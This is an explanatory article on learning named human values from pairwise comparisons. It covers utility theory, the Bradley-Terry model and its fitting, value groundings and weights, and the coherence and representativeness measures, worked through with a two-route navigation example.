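# Learning Named Human Values from Pairwise Comparisons, Compared with Imitation and Hand-Written Value Models

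## Preferences, utility and named values

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to infer what people value from evidence about them and represent it in a form a machine can compute with. It is part of value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The evidence may be people's answers when asked which of two options is better, or a record of what they did. Experts can also write the value model by hand instead of learning it.

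A traveller can drive across a city by either of two routes. Route 1 is a short trip through the centre, where congestion makes the car burn a lot of fuel. Route 2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. A navigation system cannot pick the better route for this traveller without some model of what she cares about, and the problem is how a machine could learn that model. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use this choice as their running example in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is simple, yet it can illustrate nearly all the definitions the subject needs.

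### From answers to a utility function

The two routes are *alternatives*, the general word for options under comparison (some papers say "entities"). Government policies and medical treatments can also be alternatives. The easiest question for the traveller to answer is which route she prefers. Her answer is a *qualitative pairwise comparison*. It records which alternative is better, or that they are equal, but not how much better one is. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, code such an answer as 1 if the person prefers the first alternative, 0 if she prefers the second and 0.5 if she is indifferent.

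Comparing two routes takes one question, but comparing every pair among ten takes 45, and the answers can be inconsistent. They are consistent if they form a *weak order*, which requires two conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006). Completeness means that for any two alternatives, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. She therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

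A *utility function* gives each alternative a number so that better alternatives get higher numbers and equally good ones get the same number. When there are finitely many alternatives, such a function exists exactly when the preferences form a weak order, a standard theorem stated in the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. Preferences represented by numbers must be complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. In the other direction, give each alternative a score equal to the number of alternatives it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is better than B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A is also at least as good as itself, while B is not as good as A, so A gets the higher score. Some infinite sets need a further condition. Gérard Debreu, an economist, gave the classic counterexample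 in 1954 using a lexicographic order, which ranks alternatives on one dimension and uses a second only to break ties. If both dimensions vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers reproduces that order.

Suppose the traveller prefers route 2 to route 1. Utilities of 1 for route 1 and 2 for route 2 express this, and so do 0 and 1,000. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives another utility function for the same preferences, so a ranking alone cannot show that she likes route 2 "twice as much".

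Real people do not always meet the two conditions. In a well-known case against transitivity, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drinker compares cups in a row of 1,000 coffees, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and calls each pair equal, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No utility function can match all of her answers. A traveller who does not mind one extra minute could produce the same pattern with a long enough list of routes. Completeness fails when someone cannot say, for example, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Researchers usually fit utilities with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability of preferring one alternative, so a few contradictory answers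 do not prevent a fit.

### Giving the numbers names

A single utility function would be enough for the navigation system to recommend route 2, but it would not show whether the recommendation was based on fuel or something else. Research on named values tries to fix this by splitting the utility into parts, each named after a value.

Work in this line often takes its notion of a value from Osman and d'Inverno (2023), who describe values in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour" and add that their exact meaning shifts with context and over time. A *value label* is only the name, such as efficiency or sustainability. Each label needs a *value alignment function*, a utility function that scores how well each alternative serves that value. In the route example, the efficiency score is negative travel time and the sustainability score is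 a negative fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. "Alignment" here is a property of a route, whereas most writing on AI uses the word for a property of a whole system. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were sometimes missing.

The alignment functions for all the labels in use make up the *grounding*. It fixes what the labels mean in the domain, and the same label can need different groundings in different settings. Osman and d'Inverno found this with uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supported older people rejected this definition because its older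 members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. It came to define fairness as dividing the work evenly among the helpers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people within one society and domain have roughly the same grounding, though people can also disagree about what a label means.

The alignment functions rank the routes differently, with route 1 first on efficiency and route 2 first on sustainability. The traveller's *value system* is her overall ranking, built from the grounding. Any rule could combine the separate scores, but the usual choice is a weighted sum. The *value weights* are non-negative numbers, one per label, that add up to 1 and express how much each value matters to her. Philosophers make much the same distinction between partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, and total preferences, which take everything into account.

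Now let the traveller count efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. The figures are those of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She prefers route 2, although route 1, through the city centre, is better on efficiency, the value she weights most. Route 1 scores 0.3 higher on efficiency and 0.8 lower on sustainability. Efficiency counts twice as much, so its advantage is worth 0.6, which is less than 0.8. She would switch to route 1 only if efficiency counted more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability. Dividing both weights by 3 makes them add up to 1 (2/3 and 1/3) and does not change the ranking. A weight therefore works like an exchange rate between two scores, and its size depends on the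 units of both.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that every pair has one answer for each value and one overall answer. With route 1 listed first, the traveller's record would be 1 for efficiency, 0 for sustainability and 0 overall.

This model evaluates an alternative only by how far it promotes each value, so an absolute duty, such as never to lie, does not fit into it naturally. It also cannot represent a person who wants to work against a value, since weights cannot be negative. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that people may not reason like this at all. They hypothesize that the model can still reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough to be useful, and leave testing this in real-world settings to future work.

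### Decisions that unfold in steps

A driver chooses a route one junction at a time. The usual formal model for such sequential choices is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action in a state leads to each next state.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, treated as one alternative. In the road example, the state is the stretch of road the car is on, the action is the choice of the next stretch, and a complete trip is a trajectory. People can compare trips as they compare any other alternatives.

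A *reward function* scores single steps, and the sum of these scores over a trajectory is the trajectory's utility. If route 1 had three stretches with efficiency scores of −0.4, −0.9 and −0.5, its total would be the −1.8 in the table. Each value label has its own reward function. The traveller's whole value system, a weighted sum of these values, is also a reward function, because weighting the scores before adding up the steps gives the same total as weighting them afterwards. This assumes that a trip's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its parts. That is true of travel time and fuel, but it would not be true of a liking for varied scenery, because variety depends on how the stretches differ from one another.

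A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did, but not of what she thought of the other options. A GPS log of the traveller taking route 2 is a demonstration. To learn her values from it, a method has to assume something about how she chose, usually that she took the best or nearly the best route by her own values.

### What goes in and whether the result has names

These systems differ in where their evidence comes from (comparisons, behaviour or experts) and in whether their results include named values. These two differences are easy to confuse, but they vary independently.

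| Evidence | Result with value labels | Result without value labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stated comparisons | A score for each named value, learned from answers about that value | A reward model trained on which of two outputs people prefer |
| Behaviour | Weights over a fixed list of named values, inferred from the routes a driver takes | A reward function that explains the driver's routes, or a copy of her driving |
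| Expert specification | A written formula for each named value, with weights or a ranking | A hand-written reward function for a task |

Developers use the reward models in the first row to tune chatbots. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the model scores highly. This is learning from preferences, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that the learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values. For example, a high score does not show whether a reply was rated highly for being honest or merely for being polite.

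Behaviour can lead to named results. In the second stage of their method, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hold the grounding (the reward functions for the named values) fixed and learn only a driver's weights. The algorithm starts from a guess, computes how a driver with those weights would behave, compares how often this simulated driver and the real one make each move, and shifts the weights to shrink the difference. The result is a set of weights, such as two thirds efficiency and one third sustainability, learned without asking the driver anything. The names come from the grounding, which was learned from comparisons here, but the weights could be learned in the same way with a grounding from questionnaires.

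In the more familiar approach, a machine learns how to behave without learning named values. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine learns from a person's actions and teaching while the two work towards a shared goal. The machine may end up acting well by the person's standards, but it does not learn a separate representation of any particular value that someone else could inspect.

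### Where the labels come from

Someone has to choose which values to consider, such as efficiency, before anyone can learn alignment functions for them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) calls this step *value identification* and separates it from two later steps, estimating each person's value system and combining these systems into one for the group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this scheme omits learning the grounding, which must also come after identification.

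Labels can come from psychological theory. The best-known list is Shalom Schwartz's, which *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* counts among those meant to apply across cultures. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) summarises it as ten values arranged in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. A ready-made list saves work, but *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* reports complaints that such lists are too generic for practical applications and that experts drew them up without involving the people concerned. Schwartz's ten values do not include efficiency or comfort, which matter a good deal to drivers.

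The other source of values is the setting. uHelp's central value, fairness, came from design meetings with prospective users. When Osman and d'Inverno worked with doctors and firefighters, the institutions gave them the relevant values. Such consultation usually reaches only a few people. Axies, a method from Liscio et al. (2022), identifies values for one context. In their tests, its lists were more specific to the context than general lists, were better suited to labelling texts, and did not depend on who applied the method. However, a small group of experts still identifies the values, and stakeholders take part only through the written opinions that the experts analyse.

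The learning methods start from a fixed list of values, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state as the first assumption of their framework. Suppose the traveller avoids the city centre because heavy traffic frightens her, but the list contains only efficiency and sustainability. A method that learns from her repeated choice of the highway will attribute it to a concern about fuel, and more data will not correct the error.

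## The case for learning from stated comparisons

Once a group has settled on its list of values, someone has to judge how well each alternative serves each value. People can do this without a numerical scale by comparing alternatives, for example by saying which of two routes is more sustainable. They can also score each alternative, for example by rating the sustainability of route 1 from 0 to 10. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that scoring methods need a number from every person for every possible decision on every value. Ten routes and three values already require 30 scores per person. A person's 7 on Monday also may not mean the same as their 7 on Friday, and two people may use the scale differently.

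The usual argument for comparisons is that they are easier to make. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, say that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score, but they assume this rather than test it. The statistician Ralph Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives more specific reasons from tasting experiments. Taste and smell have no natural measuring scale, and tasters judge more easily and tire less when they have only a few samples in front of them. The fatigue argument supports using small sets of samples rather than comparisons in particular, since a taster could also score two samples at a time.

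Comparisons can also cover options that nobody would choose and that therefore never appear in a GPS log. An interviewer can ask a driver to compare any two trips, including two bad ones or one on a road that does not exist yet. In the train-route study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, 388 people in Switzerland each made nine choices between two routes, which differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. A navigation system needs this kind of evidence when an accident closes all the good routes and the system has to rank the poor ones.

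People can also judge a task they cannot do themselves. A passenger who has never learned to drive can still say which of two rides was more comfortable. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose own method asks experts for demonstrations, acknowledges that comparisons are useful where people find good demonstrations hard to provide, but adds that they generally give less information per query. An answer of "better" or "worse" carries at most one bit, while a log of a trip across thirty junctions records thirty decisions. The case for comparisons therefore depends on how much a fitting method can learn from a modest number of such answers.

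### A probability for every answer

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by predicting only the probability of each answer. If A is a utility function and e and e′ are two alternatives, then

p(e over e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′))

Dividing top and bottom by exp A(e) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(A(e) − A(e′)))), so only the gap between the two utilities matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Route 1's lead of 0.3 on efficiency gives a 57% chance that the traveller calls it the more efficient one. The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), which simplifies the arithmetic below. Adding the same number to every utility changes no prediction, so analysts have to fix the zero point, either by setting one alternative's utility to 0 or by making all the utilities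 sum to 0 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

Fitting the model means finding the utilities under which the answers people gave are as probable as possible. Each answer adds a penalty, called the loss, and the fitting program makes the total as small as it can:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here y is the answer, coded 1 for e, 0 for e′ and 0.5 for a tie. Only the first term remains when y is 1, and only the second when y is 0. If the model gives e a 99% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.01 when the person chooses e and 4.6 when she chooses e′, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. When y is 0.5, the loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so a tie pulls the two utilities together. (In the preprint of the train-route study, log p appears in both terms. This must be a misprint, because the loss would then be −log p whatever the person answered.)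 Treating a tie as half a win for each side is a convenience, and Fang and colleagues list older models in which ties have their own probability.

The program lowers the loss by gradient descent, changing each utility a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss is p − y with respect to A(e) and y − p with respect to A(e′). If both utilities start at 0, so that p is 0.5, and the traveller prefers e, the slopes are −0.5 and +0.5. With a step size of 0.1, A(e) rises to 0.05, A(e′) falls to −0.05, and p rises to 0.525. A second identical answer would move each utility by slightly less, 0.0475. If the model had already given her answer a 95% chance, the step would have been only 0.005. Each correction is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the answer. The program goes through the answers repeatedly until the corrections cancel out, which for a single pair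 happens when p equals the share of answers favouring e.

### Three alternatives and twenty answers

Suppose that 8 of 10 answers favour A over B, and 7 of 10 favour B over C. The utility gap between A and B is then ln(8/2) = ln 4 = 1.39, and the gap between B and C is ln(7/3) = 0.85. With C at 0, B is at 0.85 and A is at about 2.2. The model can also predict the choice between A and C, which nobody has compared. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds of A over C are 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

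If ten people are then asked about A and C, and only 6 favour A, the model has to fit three observed shares with two utility gaps, and it cannot fit them all exactly. The best fit gives A over B 67% (against 80% in the answers), B over C 57% (against 70%) and A over C 73% (against 60%). The new answers concern only A and C, but they change the predictions for all three pairs. With n alternatives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but, as Fang and colleagues note, only n − 1 free utilities, so the model gets its predictions for unseen pairs by ruling out most of the patterns that answers could form. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The 80–70–60 pattern breaks that rule, as does a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

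Whether real answers obey the rule can be tested. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all, in which no taster compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted utilities imply that 62% would prefer the third to the fourth. For the other five pairs, the model's predicted counts differ from the actual counts by no more than chance would produce. In Bradley's fairly extensive experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well, and when it failed, some product often had a characteristic that the others lacked. This is encouraging, but versions of one food product are more alike than the options in most moral choices, so the model may not fit as well for values like fairness.

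### When no finite gap fits best

Suppose all 10 answers favour A over B. A gap of 2.2 between their scores gives a total loss of about 1.05, a gap of 5 gives 0.07 and a gap of 10 gives 0.0005. A wider gap always fits better, so no gap is best. The fitting program will still report one, but its size only reflects when the program stopped.

Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite solution exists exactly when every alternative is connected to every other by a chain in which each alternative beat the next at least once. In the first example, the two dissenting answers supplied the chain from B back to A, and one would have been enough.

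The condition can fail in two ways. The first is that nobody compared anything in one group with anything in the other, in which case no amount of data will settle the ranking between them, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). The second is that one group won every comparison with the other. Bradley alters his taste test so that the second and third versions always beat the first and fourth. The odds within each pair are still finite, at 46 to 17 between the second and third versions and 23 to 34 between the first and fourth, but the gap between the two pairs is infinite.

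If a traveller always answers according to one strict ranking, her top route never loses and Ford's condition fails. The plain method therefore has no finite solution for the people whose preferences best fit the textbook definition. The usual remedy is to penalize large utilities or to use a nearly equivalent prior that treats extreme gaps as unlikely. One simple prior adds an imaginary win for each side, so ten wins out of ten become 11 to 1 and the estimated gap is ln 11 = 2.4. With half a win for each side, the gap would be ln 21 = 3.0. The analyst's choice of prior thus strongly affects the size of the gap, although the answers determine which alternative is ahead.

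### Alternatives nobody has compared

So far each alternative has had its own utility, so a new road would have none. A model can score a new road if utility is a function of features that every alternative has. In the linear version, each feature has a coefficient, and utility is the sum of the features weighted by their coefficients. A gradient step then changes each coefficient in proportion to how much the two alternatives differ on that feature.

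One answer about two routes can change the estimates for other routes in the city, because the model uses the same coefficients for all of them. In the navigation example, the scores for time and fuel are (−1.8, −2.0) for route 1 and (−2.1, −1.2) for route 2, and both coefficients start at 0.5. The model gives route 1 a 44% chance of being preferred, and the traveller says she prefers route 2. One step of size 0.1 lowers the time coefficient to 0.487 and raises the fuel coefficient to 0.535. The estimated value of a third route with scores of (−1.5, −2.5), which no one has asked her about, then drops from −2.00 to −2.07.

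The step also moved the estimate in the wrong direction, giving fuel the larger coefficient even though this traveller counts time twice as heavily as fuel. The program fitted her answer correctly, since that answer is compatible with any ratio of time to fuel below 2.7. Only questions with a different trade-off can narrow the range further.

A neural network can replace the weighted sum without changing the loss. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a small network for each named value, with three hidden layers and the four route features as input. The reward models behind chatbots also use neural networks, with text as input, which lets them score replies that no annotator has seen. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), where the simulated users had nonlinear preferences, a linear model's error rate never fell below 10%, while a more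 flexible model kept improving. Asking more questions does not help if the function cannot represent the preferences. But a flexible function can behave unpredictably for alternatives unlike any in the data, and there is no way to tell from the formula when this happens.

### From handwriting to reward models

The idea of measuring values through comparisons dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that an observer may answer differently when shown the same pair again. He assumed that each item produces a reaction that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports which of the two reactions is stronger. The share of answers favoring one item then gives the distance between the two. In his simplest case, where all reactions vary equally and follow a bell curve, two items are 1.19 standard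 deviations apart if 80% of answers favor one of them. Thurstone applied the law to the excellence of handwriting and to opinions on disputed public issues, neither of which has a physical unit. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct".

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula in a 1929 study of chess competition. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, with food research in mind. In one of their examples, two judges each made 15 comparisons of roast pork from hogs on three diets, with five comparisons for each pair of diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When Bradley and Terry pooled the answers, the diets looked about equal, and only a separate test for disagreement showed that the judges had opposite tastes.

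The formula differs from Thurstone's simplest case mainly in using a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. For the A, B and C example, Thurstone's version predicts 91% and Bradley-Terry predicts 90%. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in applications. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cautions that the choice of model within this family can still significantly affect how well the parameters can be estimated.

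The economist Daniel McFadden interpreted the formula differently in 1973. In his random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst observes only part of that utility and treats the rest as random. If the unobserved parts are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, choices between two options follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The randomness represents what the analyst does not know, whereas Thurstone attributed it to the observer. If 80% of choices favor A, it might be that each person wavers or that 80% of people firmly prefer A, and the formula is the same in both cases. McFadden also made utility depend on measured features such as time and cost, so that a planner could forecast demand for a train line before anyone built it.

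The UTA method, which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published in 1982, has no random element. It starts with a person's ranking of a few alternatives she knows well and looks for one utility curve per criterion. The curves must add up to a total between 0 and 1, and each alternative must score at least a small margin more than the one ranked below it. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under such constraints, finds the curves. If no curves satisfy every constraint, the program allows errors and minimises their sum. A perfectly consistent person's answers do not push the utilities to infinity, because the total cannot exceed 1. But UTA does not use the difference between choosing an alternative 8 times out of 10 and choosing it 10 times out of 10, and many different sets of curves will usually reproduce the same ranking. It is arguably the more natural tool for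 a single careful decision-maker willing to rank a few options. Bradley-Terry suits large collections of noisy answers from many people, which is what AI developers tend to have.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to learn a reward function. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They fitted a neural reward function to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, trained the system to earn that reward, and asked people to compare new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Anyone could recognise the better attempt, even though hardly anyone could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the joints or easily written a reward for it. This is probably the clearest example supporting the argument that people can judge behaviour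 they can't perform themselves.

### How many questions, and which ones

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how one chooses the pairs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which argues for a rival method, calculates that if pairs of K options are drawn at random, it takes on the order of K² log K questions for every pair to appear, or about 45,000 for 100 options. Sorting the options as answers come in takes only about K log K questions, or several hundred for 100 options. However, sorting requires each answer before the next question can be chosen, and it relies on the answers being consistent.

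The comparison is somewhat unfair to random questions, because under the Bradley-Terry model a learner can infer the pairs it hasn't seen from chains of comparisons. Fang and colleagues survey results showing that on the order of K log K random pairs are enough to recover the utilities of all K options, with an error that shrinks as K grows. The number of comparisons needed to sort K items grows at the same rate. The recovery results hold only if the model is right, and the constants may be large.

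Pukdee and colleagues find that how many comparisons are needed depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the utility gap between the alternatives that the system will have to rank. The wider the gap, the larger the error an estimate can contain without reversing the order. Connectivity measures how well the questions link the alternatives that matter later. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four chatbot datasets and tested all four models on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. A model trained on a set with smaller margins but the best connectivity reached 78%, and models trained on two sets devoted largely to safety, with large margins and poor connectivity, reached 74% and 75%. The study covered only four datasets, and its test labels came from another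 reward model rather than from people. Still, the practical advice that the questions should resemble the decisions the system will face is plausible.

A system can also choose each question based on the answers so far. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses about the traveller, that she counts time and fuel equally or that she counts time double. Asking about a route that is better on both time and fuel would not help, since both hypotheses predict the same answer, and neither would a pair of routes to which both hypotheses give even odds. The learner should instead offer her a route that is 0.4 better on time and 0.6 worse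 on fuel, which she would tend to accept if time counts double and refuse if it does not. If the two hypotheses gave her an 80% and a 20% chance of accepting, her answer would be so noisy that it would provide only about 0.28 bits on average, out of the 1 bit needed to settle which hypothesis is right.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, one such strategy saved 545 questions. Noisier answers raised the total number of questions needed but increased the relative advantage of choosing them well. This is evidence against the worry that adaptive questioning depends on reliable answers. That worry applies to sorting, where one wrong answer can misplace an option, but much less to a learner that treats every answer as uncertain evidence. However, the users were simulated, with noise of a kind the experimenters specified. Christiano and colleagues, who used both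 real and simulated judges, selected clips on which several reward models disagreed. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random.

Savings on that scale also suggest that such methods may need many questions. The Swiss travellers answered only nine each. To learn one person's utilities from so few answers, a system has to either use other people's answers too or determine most of the result in advance through its choice of features.

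## How learned utilities are tied to named values

Nine answers are too few to learn a traveller's utility for every route from scratch, but they may be enough to learn how much she cares about time, money and comfort if the model has already learned from other people's answers how routes compare on each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues base their method for learning a society's values on this split between how options compare on each value and how much each person cares about it. They use two kinds of question, each aimed mainly at one of these parts.

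### Two kinds of question

The first kind of question, such as "Which route is more comfortable?", concerns a single value. The answers train the value alignment function labelled comfort, and the function for every other label is trained on its own set of answers. The second kind, such as "Which route would you take?", concerns the overall choice. Those answers train the weights that combine the functions into one person's utility. Ordinary preference learning, including the training of chatbot reward models, uses only the second kind.

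Overall choices alone cannot determine which learned function represents which named value. Suppose a model has two functions with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Swapping the functions along with their weights leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the choices cannot determine which function to call "efficiency". One remedy would be to give each function only one feature, much as UTA fits one curve per criterion. In the Swiss train-route study, however, every function receives all four features of a route, so the comfort function could in principle respond to the ticket price, and only the answers about comfort tie it to comfort.

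The papers differ on who answers the value questions. In the general version of the method, each person answers for herself, and different people may compare different pairs. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) give the value questions to domain experts and ask other people only for their choices. The data in the train-route study contained only travellers' choices, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the value answers from definitions. The faster route counted as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had a shorter interval, and the researchers did not constrain which route the model rated as more comfortable. Because the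 researchers chose the definitions, the study can test whether the method learns them but not whether travellers share them.

The 2026 version for multi-step decisions needs both kinds of answer for every pair, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated people. The published settings for a simulated driving task imply about three million answers in a single run, from 250 rounds in which 15 agents each compared 200 pairs. A survey of real people could collect only a tiny fraction of that. The version with experts looks more practical, provided that people accept the experts' judgement of what comfort is.

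### From features to a person's utility

In the train-route study, a separate neural network for each value turns a route's four features into a score. The last step of each network makes the score negative, so it works like a penalty and the best routes score close to zero. The networks are the same for everyone, and only the weights on the values differ between people.

The weights have to be positive and add up to 1, but gradient descent can push a number in any direction. If the program adjusted the weights directly, some might become negative. It therefore adjusts an unrestricted number ω for each of the m values and computes the weights from these numbers with a formula called softmax:

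w_i = exp ω_i / (exp ω_1 + … + exp ω_m)

An exponential is always positive, so a weight can approach zero but never reach it. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. If ω is 0.69 for efficiency and 0 for sustainability, the exponentials are 2 and 1, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

Person j's utility for an alternative e is then the weighted sum of its scores:

U_j(e) = w_j1 A_1(e) + … + w_jm A_m(e)

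The Bradley-Terry formula appears twice in this model. Applied to the difference between two comfort scores, it predicts which route people will call more comfortable. Applied to the difference between two values of U_j, it predicts which route person j will take. (The method can also fit one set of weights to a whole group of similar people, as it does in the train-route study.)

With three values, a person has only two free weights, because those two determine the third. Even nine choices can therefore be informative. However, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that their method needs more data for a new person than systems that describe each user with a learned list of unnamed numbers.

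### Counting how often the model agrees

*Coherence* measures how well an alignment function reproduces the value answers. For one value v it is

coherence = 1 − (1/|J|) Σ_j (1/|D_jv|) Σ δ(p, y)

Here J is the set of people, |J| is the number of people, and D_jv is the set of person j's answers about value v. The inner sum runs over those answers. For each answer, p is the model's predicted probability and y is the coded answer. The term δ is 0 if p and y are both above, both below or both equal to one half. Otherwise it is 1, which counts as an error.

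Suppose Ann answers four questions about comfort and the function agrees with three of her answers, while Ben answers two and the function agrees with one. The error rates are 0.25 and 0.5, their average is 0.375, and the coherence is 0.625. Pooling all six answers would give 4/6, or 0.67, but the formula gives Ann and Ben equal influence even though Ann answered more questions. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over its values, so if the only other value is efficiency, with a coherence of 1, the grounding has a coherence of 0.81.

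*Representativeness* applies the same count to people's own choices:

representativeness = 1 − (1/|J|) Σ_j (1/|D_j|) Σ δ(p, y)

D_j now contains person j's overall choices, and p is computed from the weighted sum U_j, using the weights assigned to that person. If Ann and Ben each make nine choices and the model reproduces all of Ann's and six of Ben's, the error rates are 0 and 1/3, and the representativeness is 0.83.

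Both measures run from 0 to 1, but a model that guesses at random would get about 0.5 when there are no ties. A neural network almost never gives two different routes exactly the same score, so it will get nearly every reported tie wrong, even if it gives one route only a 51% probability of being preferred. The measures also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, although gap size matters once the program adds the scores together. A comfort function that puts two routes 0.01 apart has the same coherence as one that puts them 5 apart, as long as the order is the same.

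### Why fit both parts together

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a small counterexample, with two values and three alternatives, to the obvious procedure of learning the alignment functions first and the weights afterwards. In terms of routes, suppose a traveller ranks three routes, from best to worst, as A, C, B on efficiency and B, C, A on sustainability. Route C is a compromise, since it comes second on both values. When asked which route she would take, she ranks A first, B second and C last.

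Two groundings agree with everything she said about the separate values, and they differ only in the sustainability score of route C:

| | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Route B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Route C | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Both groundings have a coherence of 1. With the first, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give utilities of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, which matches her ranking. With the second, the same weights give C a utility of 0.46 and rank it above B.

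No other weights fit both of her preferences. She prefers A to B, so w_1 must be larger than w_2. She also prefers B to C, so w_2 must be larger than 0.3w_1 + 0.7w_2. Subtracting 0.7w_2 from both sides gives 0.3w_2 > 0.3w_1, so w_2 must be larger than w_1, which contradicts the first condition.

In the second grounding, route C lies on the straight line between A and B, so any weighted sum puts its utility between theirs, and C can never come last. More generally, if A and B keep their scores and C scores (a, b), some weights reproduce her ranking if and only if a + b is less than 1. Her overall choices therefore show that C must lie below the line, which her value answers left open. A program that had already fixed the scores could not use this information.

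The difference also appeared in the training data. With one set of weights for everybody, the program reproduced about 75% of people's choices when it learned the parts in sequence and 81% when it learned them together. Coherence was perfect in both cases.

The same researchers nevertheless fit the two parts one after the other in their 2026 journal paper. This carries the risk shown by the counterexample, that no weights may fit a person's choices even when the grounding passes its own test without error. It would then be impossible to tell from the record whether the person combines values nonlinearly or the grounding got the gaps wrong.

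Joint fitting has its own risk, because each choice changes the scores as well as the weights. In the earlier example with the two car routes, a model with equal weights gave route 1 a 44% chance of being chosen, and the traveller preferred route 2. With joint fitting, one step of size 0.1 lowers both of route 1's scores by about 0.02. The model then rates route 1 as slightly less efficient, although the traveller said nothing about efficiency.

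Each choice affects a value's score in proportion to the person's weight on that value. If the prediction errors are equal, the choices of someone with a weight of 0.9 on comfort affect the comfort function nine times as much as those of someone with a weight of 0.1. Without a constraint, the function labelled comfort could come to represent whatever predicts the choices of people who are supposed to care about comfort.

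### Putting the value answers first

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues guard against this drift with a nested optimisation. The inner problem is to find a grounding with the highest possible coherence. The outer problem is to find the weights that best represent people's choices using only such a grounding, so the method never gives up coherence to gain representativeness. When there are several groups, the outer problem also rewards differences between them.

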